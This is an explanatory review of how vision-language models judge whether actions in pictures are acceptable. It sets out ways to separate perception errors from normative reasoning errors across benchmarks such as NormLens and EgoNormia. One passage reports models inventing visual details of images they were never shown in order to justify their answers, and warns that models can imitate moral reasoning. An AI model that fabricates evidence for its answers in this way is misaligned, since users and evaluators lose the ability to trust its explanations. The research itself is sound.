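# Do vision-language models misread the scene or misjudge the norm? Separating two sources of error in moral judgments of pictures

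## What does it mean for a model to misread a scene or misjudge a norm?

A vision-language model takes images or video frames together with text and produces text. A user can show it a photograph and ask what is in it, or whether the person in it is behaving acceptably. Questions of the second kind come up when a model moderates content, advises someone about their surroundings or controls a robot that works near people. Models get many of them wrong. A model may answer wrongly because it missed something in the picture, or because it took in the picture well enough but judged the behavior badly. The answer, often a single word such as "okay" or "wrong", looks the same in both cases. Since 2023, several research groups have run experiments that help to tell which error occurred.

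### How a picture reaches a language model

According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), most vision-language models have an image encoder, a language model and some mechanism that connects them. A typical encoder cuts the image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers). A transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies language models, then adjusts each vector using all the others. In this way, the vector for a patch of curved black plastic can come to show that the patch is part of a steering wheel.

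The language model cannot use these vectors directly, because it works with vectors that represent pieces of words. Many systems therefore add a projector, a small network that converts the image vectors into the kind the language model uses. In the notation of *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the encoder E maps an image x to a series of patch vectors V = E(x), and the projector P converts each of them separately, Z = P(V). The language model receives Z joined to the user's question and processes the converted patches as if they were words. It then writes its answer one piece of a word at a time. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also describes models that take in the image through extra layers inside the language model (cross-attention), and others that feed image and text into a single transformer from the start.

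In the arrangement above, the encoder processes the picture without regard to the question, and whatever it keeps is still available when the question arrives. A caption includes only what its writer chose to mention. "A man sits in a car with a book" fairly describes many photographs, but it leaves open whether the man is driving.

Two tests have measured how much information is lost when a caption replaces an image. In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models describe 657 images, then had a separate language model answer multiple-choice questions from the descriptions alone. Compared with answering from the image, scores fell by 9.2 to 16.4 percent for the strong proprietary models of late 2025 and by 11 to 32.4 percent for open models. *Read Before You Use* (2026) reports a similar test on 245 items whose images held enough information to answer a question. After captions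 replaced the images, 60.8 percent of the items still held enough when GPT-4o-mini wrote the captions, and 67.3 percent when Qwen3-VL-4B did. The captions tended to omit small details, such as the seeds in a game character's hand or the fact that dates on a whiteboard were crossed out. Neither test involved moral questions, but a moral judgment can also depend on details this small.

### Norms that the setting can reverse

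The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. These rules range from the ban on theft to how close one should stand to someone while talking. In *EgoNormia*, a test built on first-person video, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe norms as shared expectations about how people behave around one another. Here, "norm" means a shared expectation about what is acceptable in a given situation, whether it concerns morality or manners.

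Many norms are defeasible, meaning that context can change whether an action is acceptable. The standard example comes from *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023). It is fine for two people to read a book together on a sofa, but wrong for someone to read one while driving, because drivers need to watch the road. The phrase "reading a book" describes the action in both cases.

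Those words alone suggest "okay". *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a collection of everyday rules of conduct, uses choosing to read before bed as its example of an action that cultural norms barely address, if at all. Further information can then make an action more or less acceptable. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022) calls information that supports the initial judgment a strengthener and information that undercuts it a weakener, terms borrowed from the study of defeasible inference. Contexts also combine. In the examples from *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), setting a fire becomes more acceptable at a barbecue and less so for revenge, and a camping trip in a field of dry grass involves two considerations at once.

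Han and colleagues put the context into a picture, where Rao and colleagues put it into words. Their dataset, NormLens, pairs about 2,000 photographs with short descriptions of actions, and they instructed a language model to propose actions that are generally fine but wrong in a particular setting. A model that attends only to the text will therefore tend to answer "okay". A picture can also make an action seem more acceptable than its description does. In an example from *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026), someone accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. This sounds risky in words, but the picture shows a visibly overheated person, a concerned older adult and a public place in daylight, and the human judges rated the action as neutral.

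### From pixels to verdict

Suppose a picture shows a man at the wheel of a moving car with a book open in front of him, and a model is asked whether reading a book is okay here. To answer "wrong" for the right reason, the model has to get several things right.

| Step | What the picture calls for | An error that ends in "okay" |
|---|---|---|
| Detect objects and people | A man, a book, a steering wheel, a road ahead | The model misses the wheel and the road and registers a man sitting with a book |
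| Read the situation | The man is driving | The model takes the car to be parked, or the man to be a passenger |
| Find the relevant norm | Drivers keep their attention on the road | The only norm the model brings to bear is that reading is a good use of time |
| Weigh competing norms | Safety outranks whatever speaks for reading now | The book is a guidebook, a passenger wants directions, and the model ranks helpfulness above safety |
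| Answer | "Wrong" | The model's reasoning arrives at "wrong" and its output is "okay" all the same |

This is an analyst's breakdown of the task. A neural network may not go through the steps in order, and some doubt that seeing and judging can be separated so clearly. Still, researchers who study moral judgment have arrived at similar lists. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) assess how well language models identify morally relevant features, weight them, attach reasons to them, combine the reasons into a judgment and notice when information is missing. Noticing missing information matters a good deal for photographs, since a still image may not show whether a car is moving. NormLens offers three answers (wrong, okay, impossible to do here), but no option for a model to say it cannot tell.

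A perception failure is a wrong verdict caused by the model missing or misidentifying something visible in the picture, as in the top row of the table. A normative reasoning failure is a wrong verdict reached even though the model read the relevant facts of the scene correctly. The model may not know the norm about drivers, for example, or may wrongly rank safety against helpfulness. Rezaei and colleagues built their test around conflicts between norms, as in the second example. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. The norm of cooperation is a reason to step in and help, while the norm of safety is a reason to keep one's distance. They count getting to dry ground first as the correct answer.

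Situation reading is the step between seeing and judging, in which a model works out from visible things what is going on: roles, relationships, intentions and the kind of setting. A model can name every object in a car and still take the driver for a passenger. In one error that Rezaei and colleagues print, Gemini 1.5 Pro took a scene for a "leg press exercise" and chose to help with the lift. In another, o3-mini, which worked from a written description of the video, took housework for entertainment and overlooked that the women in the scene needed help. Whether such mistakes count as bad perception or bad reasoning depends partly on how the categories are defined. Rezaei and colleagues count misinterpreted situations as reasoning errors, and that choice affects how large each category's share of the errors looks.

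A written story states many of the facts that a model would have to work out from a picture. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tests models on five norms, including ones about littering and knocking, using both stories and images. All the models did better with the stories. This suggests that they have trouble getting the facts they need for a judgment from images, but it doesn't show whether they missed objects or misread what people were doing.

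Another kind of error, the evidence-use failure, spans the table's categories. The model reads the picture correctly, but its verdict does not depend on what it read. Park and colleagues found explanations that mention the image even though the verdict follows from the text of the action alone. In the driving case, such a model would write that a man is reading at the wheel, call the reading okay, and call it okay again if the picture showed a sofa or if there were no picture. When the verdict is wrong, the error also fits the definition of a normative reasoning failure. But the same model judges the sofa picture correctly, so a correct verdict does not rule out an evidence-use failure, and testing a single picture will not reveal one.

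Errors are even harder to diagnose when a model strongly tends to answer "okay." LLaVA, an open model that Han and colleagues tested in 2023, matched the annotators on 98.6 percent of the situations they had unanimously called okay but only 3.2 percent of those they had unanimously called wrong. An error in any row of the table could produce these figures. The 2023 version of LLaVA is long out of date, but the underlying problem persists in newer models. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested twelve systems, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on first-person video. The systems often proposed plausible actions and picked out relevant facts, but had trouble connecting an action to the facts and reasons that supported it.

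### Why the source of an error matters

The two failures need different repairs. If the model missed the steering wheel, it needs a better image encoder or projector. The experiments in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* train only the projector, which would do little for a model that already reports that the man is driving but misjudges the norm. That model needs better knowledge of norms. Han and colleagues tried to supply it by retraining only the language model in their caption-based systems, using machine-written examples of acceptable and unacceptable actions. Rezaei and colleagues instead gave a model norm examples from similar scenes to use while answering.

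Neither remedy is meant for a model whose verdict doesn't depend on the picture. Such a model needs training that ties its answer to the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes one method, for visual questions in general. Each training question appears once with its proper image and again with a blank image and with wrong images, and the model learns to decline unless it has the proper image.

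Correct verdicts also need checking, because a model can reach them by misreading the scene. It might mistake the inside of the car for the front row of a concert hall, judge that reading during a performance is rude, and answer "wrong". That answer would be scored as correct, but it gives no reason to expect a correct answer on a similar picture. Shown a farmer reading at the wheel of an open tractor, which looks nothing like a concert hall, the same model may well answer "okay".

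*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models asked about images they had not been given described nonexistent visual features that would justify their answers, some of which were correct. These descriptions were not noticeably different from those the models wrote when given a real image, so a model's explanation is weak evidence that it saw anything. Haas and colleagues raised a similar worry about moral judgment earlier the same year, as *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) relates. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons, and warn that a model can do well on a test of outputs alone by imitating moral reasoning.

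Li and colleagues try to score a model's reasons as well as its actions. They compare a model's answer with an annotator's on three counts: the actions it proposes (Q_A), the visible facts it reports (Q_F) and how well it ties facts and reasons to the right action (Q_S). The overall score is the geometric mean, R = (Q_A × Q_F × Q_S)^(1/3), so a very low value on any one count pulls it down. The score is designed to detect right actions with wrong reasons, but it can penalize them only mildly. When Li and colleagues replaced the reasons in the annotators' own answers with wrong ones and kept the actions and facts, R was still 0.83.

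### Whose agreement counts as correct

All of this assumes that someone knows the correct verdict, and in these studies "correct" means agreeing with the people whom the researchers asked to judge the same scenes. Han and colleagues asked five workers about each situation and discarded judgments with implausible explanations. The remaining judges were unanimous on 934 situations and divided between two of the three answers on 1,049. On about 230 more, judges gave all three answers, and the researchers left those out of the evaluation. For the divided situations, a model gets credit if it matches any judge. Reading at a concert is one of the contested cases. One person found it rude, while others found it acceptable or simply impractical.

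The judges come from only a few countries. Han and colleagues used English speakers living in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Rezaei and colleagues used only annotators from the United States. Park and colleagues state that by alignment they mean agreement with English-speaking annotators from the US and the UK, not universal moral correctness. Norms vary between cultures, so people elsewhere might share some of the verdicts that these tests count as normative reasoning failures.

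Even people who work from the same instructions do not always agree. Li and colleagues had people review labels from *EgoNormia*, and the reviewers often disagreed with the labels, mainly because the labels gave too little weight to safety and coordination. For their own dataset, they had two people annotate 20 clips independently. Agreement was 0.82 on the visible facts and 0.91 on the reasons, but only 0.61 on the final choice of action. The sample is small, but it suggests that people who list much the same facts and reasons can still weigh them differently, and that researchers can be more confident in saying a model missed the steering wheel than in saying it ranked two norms in the wrong order.

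## How can an experiment tell the two failures apart?

Researchers tell the two failures apart by asking a model the same question several times and changing the picture or text that comes with it. Suppose a model says reading a book is okay when it gets the photograph of the man at the wheel, but wrong when it gets the sentence "a man is driving a car with a book open in front of him". The model probably failed to get the facts from the photograph. If it answers "okay" both times, a better image encoder alone would probably not have helped.

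### Four inputs and the gaps between them

Most of these experiments use some or all of the four conditions below. Each condition's letter is the share of items a model gets right in that condition, and H is the share people get right.

| Condition | What the model gets besides "reading a book" | In the driving case |
|---|---|---|
| A, action only | Nothing | No picture and no description |
| C, caption pipeline | Another model's description of the picture, or its own | "A man sits in a car with a book" |
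| G, ground-truth description | A description that people wrote or checked | "A man is driving a car with a book open in front of him" |
| V, direct | The picture itself | The photograph |

The gaps have customary readings. V − A is the value of the picture, meaning what it adds to the words of the action. G − V is the perception loss, the points a model gives up because it has to extract the facts itself. H − G is the normative loss, since a model that already has a correct description can no longer blame its errors on the picture. The two losses add up to the whole distance between the model and people:

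H − V = (G − V) + (H − G)

G cancels out on the right, so the equation holds whatever G is, even if the researchers gave the model text unrelated to the pictures instead of descriptions. Whether the names "perception loss" and "normative loss" are accurate therefore depends entirely on how the researchers obtained G. C isn't in the equation, but comparing it with G shows how much a machine caption omits or gets wrong, provided that the same model judges from both.

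H usually comes from people judging the picture, while G comes from text, so part of H − G may reflect what the descriptions leave out. Asking a second group of people to judge from the descriptions alone would show how large that part is.

### What the subtraction assumes

The description has to be complete. If it doesn't mention that the car is moving, G drops for a reason unrelated to norms, but the drop still counts as normative loss in the equation. How much a description contains depends heavily on its writer's purpose. In *Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024), an early general framework for separating perception from reasoning, GPT-4o described images and GPT-3.5 answered questions from the descriptions. Accuracy was 48.4 percent with a general instruction to describe the image, and 54.5 percent when the instruction also specified what to look for based on the question.

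The description also has to be neutral, stating the facts and leaving the judgment to the model. The word "recklessly" in "A man recklessly reads at the wheel" gives away the verdict. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) guards against a similar leak in visual puzzles made of several images by having a model describe each image in isolation, so the wording cannot hint at the pattern that links them. It is hard to make a description both complete and neutral. Someone who describes a photograph without knowing the question may leave out the moving car, while someone who knows it may emphasize the car so much that the answer becomes obvious.

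*See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case, using pictures of familiar things with an edited detail, such as an animal with an extra leg. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B answered 4.2 percent of the counting questions correctly from the pictures and 100 percent from written descriptions. But each description stated the count and noted that the image had been edited, so the perfect score shows that the model could repeat a number it had just read and hardly tests its reasoning.

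G and V must come from the same reasoner, and that reasoner must handle text and pictures equally well. A model may reason better over sentences than over image vectors that carry the same facts, and part of G − V would then reflect that difference rather than a failure to see. One check is to have a model describe a picture and then answer from its own description. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Perception or Reasoning?* with four open models on 17 visual benchmarks. Accuracy from the models' own descriptions closely followed accuracy from the images (R² = 0.97), and the average drop ranged from 0.1 to 3.4 points across models. This is fairly reassuring for visual questions in general. However, descriptions may lose information while text makes reasoning easier, and these effects could offset each other. The benchmarks also contain little that resembles a judgment about norms.

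G − V is sometimes negative, meaning the model does better with the picture than with the correct description. Perception loss itself cannot be negative, so either at least one assumption failed or the gap is noise. The description may lack something that the picture shows. The model may handle text less well than pictures, or it may use a visual shortcut, such as answering "wrong" whenever it detects the inside of a car.

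Ding and colleagues found that the sign of the supposed perception loss (accuracy from text minus accuracy from the figure) can depend on how the model answers. On 436 geometry problems, Qwen3-VL-8B got 49.5 percent right from text and 54.1 percent from the figure when it answered immediately. When it reasoned step by step and took a vote over five attempts, it got 75.9 percent from text and 72.5 percent from the figure. The loss moved from −4.6 to +3.4 points, although the figures, texts and image encoder stayed the same.

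### A hundred invented items

Totals don't show what happens to individual items. In an invented example, a model judges each of 100 pictures twice, once from the picture and once from a correct description.

| Invented data | Right from the picture | Wrong from the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the description | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong from the description | 10 | 20 |

V is 60 and G is 70. If people scored 90, the equation would assign 10 points to perception and 20 to norms. But 30 items changed between the two conditions, 20 in one direction and 10 in the other, and the 10-point gap reflects only the difference between those two counts.

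The 20 items that the model got right only from the description are the best candidates for perception failures, but each could have another explanation. The model may have noticed the steering wheel in the photograph and failed to use it, the description's wording may have hinted at the right answer, or the model's second answer may have been right by luck. The 10 items it got right only from the picture suggest that some descriptions were incomplete. The model may also have reached some of these correct verdicts by misreading the scene, as when it takes a car interior for a concert hall.

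The 20 items that the model got wrong both times may not be purely normative failures. The model still got them wrong when given the facts, which points to a problem with its norms, a faulty description or a disputed label. But it may also have missed the steering wheel in those pictures. It would then have two faults, and fixing its perception alone would not change the verdict.

The 50 items that the model answered correctly in both conditions also don't prove that it read the pictures accurately. A model that tends to answer "okay" will be right in both conditions whenever "okay" is the correct label. *Do You See Me* (2025) checked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses by hand and found visual errors in 29.0 percent of those that ended in the correct answer.

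The item-level table also helps readers judge whether the difference between G and V could be due to chance, which depends only on the items that changed. If the switch to descriptions made no difference, each changed item would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would come up about 10 percent of the time. If only 10 items had changed, all in favor of the description, V and G could still have been 60 and 70, but a split that uneven would come up by chance only 0.2 percent of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart if researchers publish only the two totals. Running the same condition twice also helps, since some items will flip even when the input stays the same.

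Real data can look much like the invented table. The figures that Ding and colleagues report for Qwen3-VL-8B's immediate answers on the 436 geometry problems imply that the model solved 165 both ways, 51 only from text, 71 only from the figure and 149 neither way. Its text and figure totals differ by 20 problems, but the result changed between formats for 122. Good perception may explain few of the 71 solved only from the figure, since they make up 32.3 percent of the problems that the model failed from text, and it got 35.1 percent of the whole set right with no image at all.

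Ding and colleagues also ask the model to draw a box around every instance of the object in question. If the model's answer and boxes are both wrong, they count an error of seeing. If the answer is wrong but the boxes are right, they check the model's answer from text. If that is also wrong, they count an error of thinking, and if it is right, they conclude that the model saw the evidence but didn't use it. On the edited pictures, 69.3 percent of all answers were errors of seeing and 26.5 percent were cases where the evidence was seen but not used. G − V was 95.8 points, and more than a quarter of it was therefore not perception loss.

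### Crossing captioners with reasoners

A caption pipeline usually replaces the picture with text and also uses a different language model to do the judging, so either change could explain a difference in score from a direct model. Qiao and colleagues ran tests on MMStar, a set of questions that require the image. The small open model LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 33.1 percent when it answered directly, while GPT-3.5 scored 38.5 percent working from LLaVA's captions. GPT-4o scored 61.6 percent directly, while GPT-3.5 scored 54.7 percent from GPT-4o's captions. The two comparisons suggest opposite answers about whether captions are better than pictures.

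Both comparisons change the reasoner as well as replacing the image with a caption. GPT-3.5 probably reasoned better than the language model inside LLaVA and worse than GPT-4o. When Qiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o its own captions instead of the images, it scored 61 percent, nearly the same as with the images. So about 6.3 of the 6.9 points between the GPT-3.5 pipeline and GPT-4o with images are associated with the change of reasoner.

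A crossed design keeps the two effects apart by pairing every captioner with every reasoner. Qiao and colleagues combined four of each, with these results in percent:

| Reasoner | GPT-4o captions | GPT-4V captions | LLaVA-NeXT (34B) captions | LLaVA-v1.5-7B captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.7 | 48.5 | 44.1 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56.9 | 48.7 | 48.4 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 59.3 | 51.3 | 47.7 | 38.5 |
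| DeepSeek-V2 | 57.8 | 49.7 | 45.8 | 35.0 |

Comparing scores along a row shows the effect of better captions on one reasoner, and comparing them down a column shows the effect of a better reasoner given the same captions. The two effects depend on each other. Replacing GPT-3.5 with Llama 3 adds 4.6 points when GPT-4o writes the captions and nothing when LLaVA-v1.5-7B does. A better reasoner can do little if the caption never mentions the steering wheel.

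These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are of historical interest, but the design applies just as well to norms. The grid can have two more columns, one for human descriptions and one for the picture itself, which can be given to any reasoner that accepts images. Published tests of moral judgment often fill in less of the grid. Rezaei and colleagues, for example, had Gemini 1.5 Flash write the descriptions for all of their text-based reasoners, which gives a single column.

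### Constant answers and class averages

A score also needs to be compared with the constant-choice baseline, which is what a model would get by giving the same answer to every item. On *EgoNormia*, the best constant choice gets 25.3 percent for action and justification together, while the best model without video got 22.1 percent. The value of the video therefore looks about three points larger when measured from the model's score without video than when measured from the constant choice.

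Filtering can also widen V − A. Rezaei and colleagues removed questions that models could answer without seeing anything. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) tests factual questions about pictured people, places and species, and it excludes every item that any of its four models answered correctly from a blank white image. This is a sensible way to build a test that requires vision, but it lowers A by design, so the resulting gap does not measure how often people's everyday questions require a picture.

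Averaging accuracy across classes corrects for an uneven distribution of labels. In *NormLens*, 397 of the 934 unanimous situations are labeled "impossible", so a model that always gives that answer is right 42.5 percent of the time. Han and colleagues instead compute accuracy separately for "wrong", "okay" and "impossible" and average the three figures. A model that always gives the same answer then scores 100 on one class and 0 on the other two, for an average of 33.3. Their results list 42.5 as the majority baseline beside class-averaged model scores, but the comparable figure is 33.3. A model that scores 40 therefore does better than a constant answer, although the listed baseline suggests it does worse.

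When scores are averaged by class, a few unstable answers can move the result, because there are only 187 unanimous "wrong" situations and each counts more than twice as much as an "impossible" one. The decomposition also requires V, G and H to use the same kind of average. For defeasible norms, it helps to make a separate item-level table for each label, because a tendency to answer "okay" would produce two correct answers on "okay" items and two errors on "wrong" ones.

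### All four conditions in geometry and physics

A recent study outside moral judgment ran all four conditions with the same model answering throughout. Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, gave five models physics and geometry problems with the text of the question alone, with the model's own caption, with a human caption, and with the original diagram. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, all from 2025. The averages over the five models, in percent, were:

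| Problem set | Question only (A) | Own caption (C) | Human caption (G) | Diagram (V) | G − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 13.1 | 42.1 | 73.2 | 46.9 | 26.3 |
| OlympiadBench (geometry) | 28.9 | 33.9 | 32.4 | 32.1 | 0.3 |
| PhysReason | 28.6 | 34.0 | 39.0 | 28.7 | 10.3 |
| PhysUniBench | 33.9 | 38.6 | 37.4 | 35.4 | 2.0 |
| SeePhys | 22.9 | 25.0 | 31.6 | 26.9 | 4.7 |

The same five models appear to be limited by perception on the school problems in Geometry3K, but hardly at all on the competition problems in OlympiadBench. Perception loss therefore depends on both the model and the items used to test it. The loss on one collection of photographs, whether large or small, would not establish how well a model sees in general.

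Jaiswal and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that perception is the main bottleneck. They base it on human captions always giving the best results, but on average the models did better with their own captions than with human ones on OlympiadBench and PhysUniBench. Across the two geometry sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 71.4 percent with its own captions, 67.0 percent with human captions and 65.0 percent with the diagrams.

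Jaiswal and colleagues also count recognizing the scientific principle in a diagram as perception, and they check each machine caption's description, values and explanation against the human caption. A caption that names the relevant principle helps with the solution, so G − V may include some reasoning. In the driving case, the equivalent would be adding to the description that drivers need to watch the road.

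They do report some item-level results. Depending on the model and problem set, models failed 5.6 to 46.1 percent of the problems they had solved from the question alone once they also got the diagram. Human captions let models solve 33 to 58 percent of the geometry problems they had failed with the diagram. For Gemini the rate was 54 percent. Since it had failed about 35 in 100 geometry problems, the captions should have added about 19 correct answers, yet its accuracy rose by only 2 points. Roughly 17 in 100 problems must therefore have gone from right to wrong when a correct caption replaced the diagram. This estimate is rough because the percentages average two sets of different sizes. Still, a recovery rate alone would not show these losses. Some of the changes in both directions also occur because any model's answers vary when it repeats the same problem.

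### Repairing one half at a time

The decomposition repairs perception first and attributes whatever remains to judgment. One could equally start at the other end, by having a reliable judge work from the model's own description of the picture. If J is the accuracy of that judge, then

H − V = (J − V) + (H − J)

Here J − V is the loss from poor judgment and H − J is the loss from poor perception. The two versions can divide the loss differently, because an item that either repair would fix is credited to the repair made first, and an item that needs both is credited to the one made second. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026), a study of how models learn a visual concept from one positive example and a few negative ones, tries each repair on its own. It compares giving a model the correct attributes of each image with passing the model's own readings to a program that reasons perfectly. This comparison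 confirmed the study's main conclusion about the bottleneck for 13 of 16 models. One exception was Gemma 4 31B, which had seemed limited by reasoning but did better with correct attributes (0.849) than with perfect reasoning (0.793).

Perception and reasoning errors can overlap substantially. Yang and colleagues took only the items that a model had answered wrongly and tested whether better perception or better reasoning would correct them. To test perception, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Luna described the image in detail without seeing the question, and the original model answered again using that description. To test reasoning, one of the two stronger models answered from the original model's description, and a success counted only if the stronger model could also answer correctly from the image. On MME, a broad visual test, better descriptions corrected 79 percent of Gemma 3 27B's errors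 and better reasoning corrected 51 percent. For the much smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, the figures were 55 and 70 percent.

Each pair adds up to more than 100 percent because either repair could fix many of the errors. Averaged over the 17 benchmarks, the published ratios imply that 39 to 44 percent of a model's recoverable errors could be fixed either way. The driving case suggests how this can happen. A strong reasoner may infer from "a man behind the wheel with a book" that the man is driving, and a fuller description would say so. Yang and colleagues therefore present their measures as room for improvement and reject the idea that the measures divide up the errors. The perception side also had an advantage, because an item counted as rescued if any of four attempts succeeded, two with the description alone and two with the image added, while the reasoning side had two attempts.

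Other designs keep the picture available and ask about its contents. Vo and colleagues first test whether a model recognizes an item in the picture, such as a building, by requiring it to answer yes to the correct name and no to three wrong ones. If the model passes but gets a factual question about the building wrong, they repeat the question with the name included. In the driving case, a researcher could ask whether the man is driving, parked or riding as a passenger, and then whether reading is okay given that he is driving. Because the model sees the picture throughout, the comparison doesn't require it to handle two formats equally well. Vo and colleagues warn that the resulting labels describe how a model behaves on their tests and do not establish why it made an error, which may have more than one cause.

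*Are MLMs Trapped in the Visual Room?* (2025) applies a check of this kind to sarcasm, which is closer to social judgment than geometry is. On average, the models misjudged the sarcasm in 17.1 percent of the images they had described correctly enough to pass a perception stage. GPT-4V, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded, had error rates between 10.4 and 12.7 percent. The images that passed may be easier than the rest, so these rates may not hold for pictures that the models misread.

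The check must also test the fact that the verdict depends on. *FORGE* (2026) asks newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to inspect images of manufactured parts and assemblies. In a separate test, the models had to match letter labels on the parts with their positions, and Gemini 3 Flash was right 98.9 percent of the time on single images. *FORGE* concludes that poor localization cannot explain the failures on the full task and that the bottleneck is domain knowledge. The first conclusion is sound, but the second does not follow, because a model can locate a part perfectly and still not see that it is the wrong part or that it has a defect.

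## Does a language model working from a caption judge better than a model that sees the picture?

In 2023, Han and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 74.7 percent on NormLens when it worked from machine-written captions, while the best of four models that saw the photographs scored 41.9 percent. GPT-4 was a much stronger reasoner than any of those four models, so the result doesn't by itself show that seeing a picture is of little use or gets in the way. In later tests with more evenly matched models, the gap is far smaller, and the models that see the picture sometimes score higher.

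### The origin of the caption pipeline

The caption pipeline comes from *Socratic Models* (2022), a framework that combines separately trained models by passing text between them, without further training. *Socratic Models* tested the framework on tasks such as captioning images and matching videos to text, and Han and colleagues later applied it to norms.

In early 2023, the strongest language models available to Han and colleagues accepted only text, so the models could judge a photograph only from a caption.

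### How Han and colleagues built NormLens

Han and colleagues needed actions whose acceptability depends on the picture. In early trials, people had trouble inventing varied situations, so the researchers used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo). They gave it 15,000 image descriptions from existing collections and asked for actions that would be fine in the described scene but wrong in another. For two people sitting together on a sofa, it could propose reading a book, which would be wrong while driving a car.

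ChatGPT then screened its own proposals twice, first removing actions that would be impossible in the contrasting scene, such as following the traffic rules while running in a park, and then those that would be acceptable there after all. Everything up to this point was text. The researchers searched 1.4 million image descriptions for the one closest to each contrasting scene and took the photograph that went with it. This gave them about 18,000 pairs, each with a photograph and an action. They capped the number of pairs from common settings, such as funerals and hospitals, and drew 2,200 pairs at random. Five annotators judged each pair.

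ChatGPT had classed every one of these actions as wrong in the contrasting scene, but the annotators mostly disagreed. In the high-agreement set, the 934 situations on which the annotators were unanimous, they labeled 187 wrong, 350 okay and 397 impossible. The image search is probably part of the reason, because a photograph can loosely match the contrasting scene and still lack something the action requires.

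NormLens therefore tests two different abilities. A model has to apply a norm to tell "wrong" from "okay", but to recognize "impossible" it mostly has to compare the action with what is in the scene.

### The 2023 results

Han and colleagues tested five language models, first with the action alone and then with captions from BLIP-2, an open vision-language model. They also tested four direct models, including BLIP-2. The table shows the percentage of high-agreement situations that the main models got right under each label, and the average across the three labels.

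| Input | Model | Wrong | Okay | Impossible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | Vicuna-13B | 19.8 | 97.7 | 2.3 | 39.9 |
| Action only | ChatGPT | 32.6 | 91.1 | 2.8 | 42.2 |
| Action only | GPT-4 | 30.5 | 97.4 | 1.8 | 43.2 |
| BLIP-2 caption | Vicuna-13B | 18.7 | 99.1 | 8.3 | 42.1 |
| BLIP-2 caption | ChatGPT | 71.1 | 67.7 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| BLIP-2 caption | GPT-4 | 61.5 | 73.7 | 88.9 | 74.7 |
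| Picture | LLaVA (Vicuna-13B) | 3.2 | 98.6 | 1.0 | 34.3 |
| Picture | BLIP-2 (Flan) | 18.7 | 99.4 | 1.3 | 39.8 |
| Picture | InstructBLIP (Flan) | 24.6 | 98.6 | 2.5 | 41.9 |
| Picture | InstructBLIP (Vicuna-13B) | 15.5 | 98.9 | 2.5 | 39.0 |

In eight of the ten rows, the model got more than 90 percent of the okay situations right, at most a third of the wrong ones and hardly any of the impossible ones, which means it answered "okay" to almost everything. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 with captions behaved differently.

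All four direct models beat the comparable baseline of 33.3 for always choosing the most frequent label, though LLaVA only barely. Han and colleagues state that the direct models do worse than this baseline, but they use its unaveraged value of 42.5.

Captions raised GPT-4's average by 31.5 points, but most of this gain has little to do with norms. Its score on the "impossible" label, one of three weighted equally, rose by 87.1 points, which accounts for 29.0 of the 31.5. With captions, GPT-4 recognized about 115 of the 187 wrong situations instead of 57, but about 83 fewer of the okay ones. Across the 537 situations labeled wrong or okay, it gave fewer correct verdicts with captions (about 373) than without them (about 398). If these two labels count equally, its average rises from 64.0 to 67.6, on a scale where a model that always answers "okay" gets 50.

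These figures may understate what GPT-4 could tell about norms from the captions. If a caption left out an object that the action requires, GPT-4 may have answered "impossible" for a scene the annotators called okay. That error would come from the caption, not from bad moral judgment. Still, the 74.7 largely reflects how well GPT-4 noticed when an action was impossible in the scene.

ChatGPT's captioned score of 71.1 on the wrong situations, the highest in the table, also needs some caution. ChatGPT had selected the situations for being wrong in the first place, and Han and colleagues suspect that this helped it. (They also tried ChatGPT with correct descriptions, which raised its score on the wrong situations and lowered it on the others.)

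### Was reasoning what made the difference?

Han and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is crucial, and two comparisons in their data support this. The first keeps the captions fixed and changes the language model. With the same BLIP-2 captions, the average was 36.4 for GPT-3 Curie, 36.6 for GPT-3 Davinci, 42.1 for Vicuna, 63.9 for ChatGPT and 74.7 for GPT-4. Davinci did slightly worse with captions than without them, so a description of the scene was evidently of little use to a model that couldn't reason from it.

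The other comparison uses BLIP-2 as both a judge and a captioner. BLIP-2 scored 39.8 when it judged the photographs itself, but GPT-4 scored 74.7 when it judged from BLIP-2's captions. BLIP-2 must therefore have detected and described much of what the verdicts depended on, so misreading the scene is unlikely to explain most of its errors.

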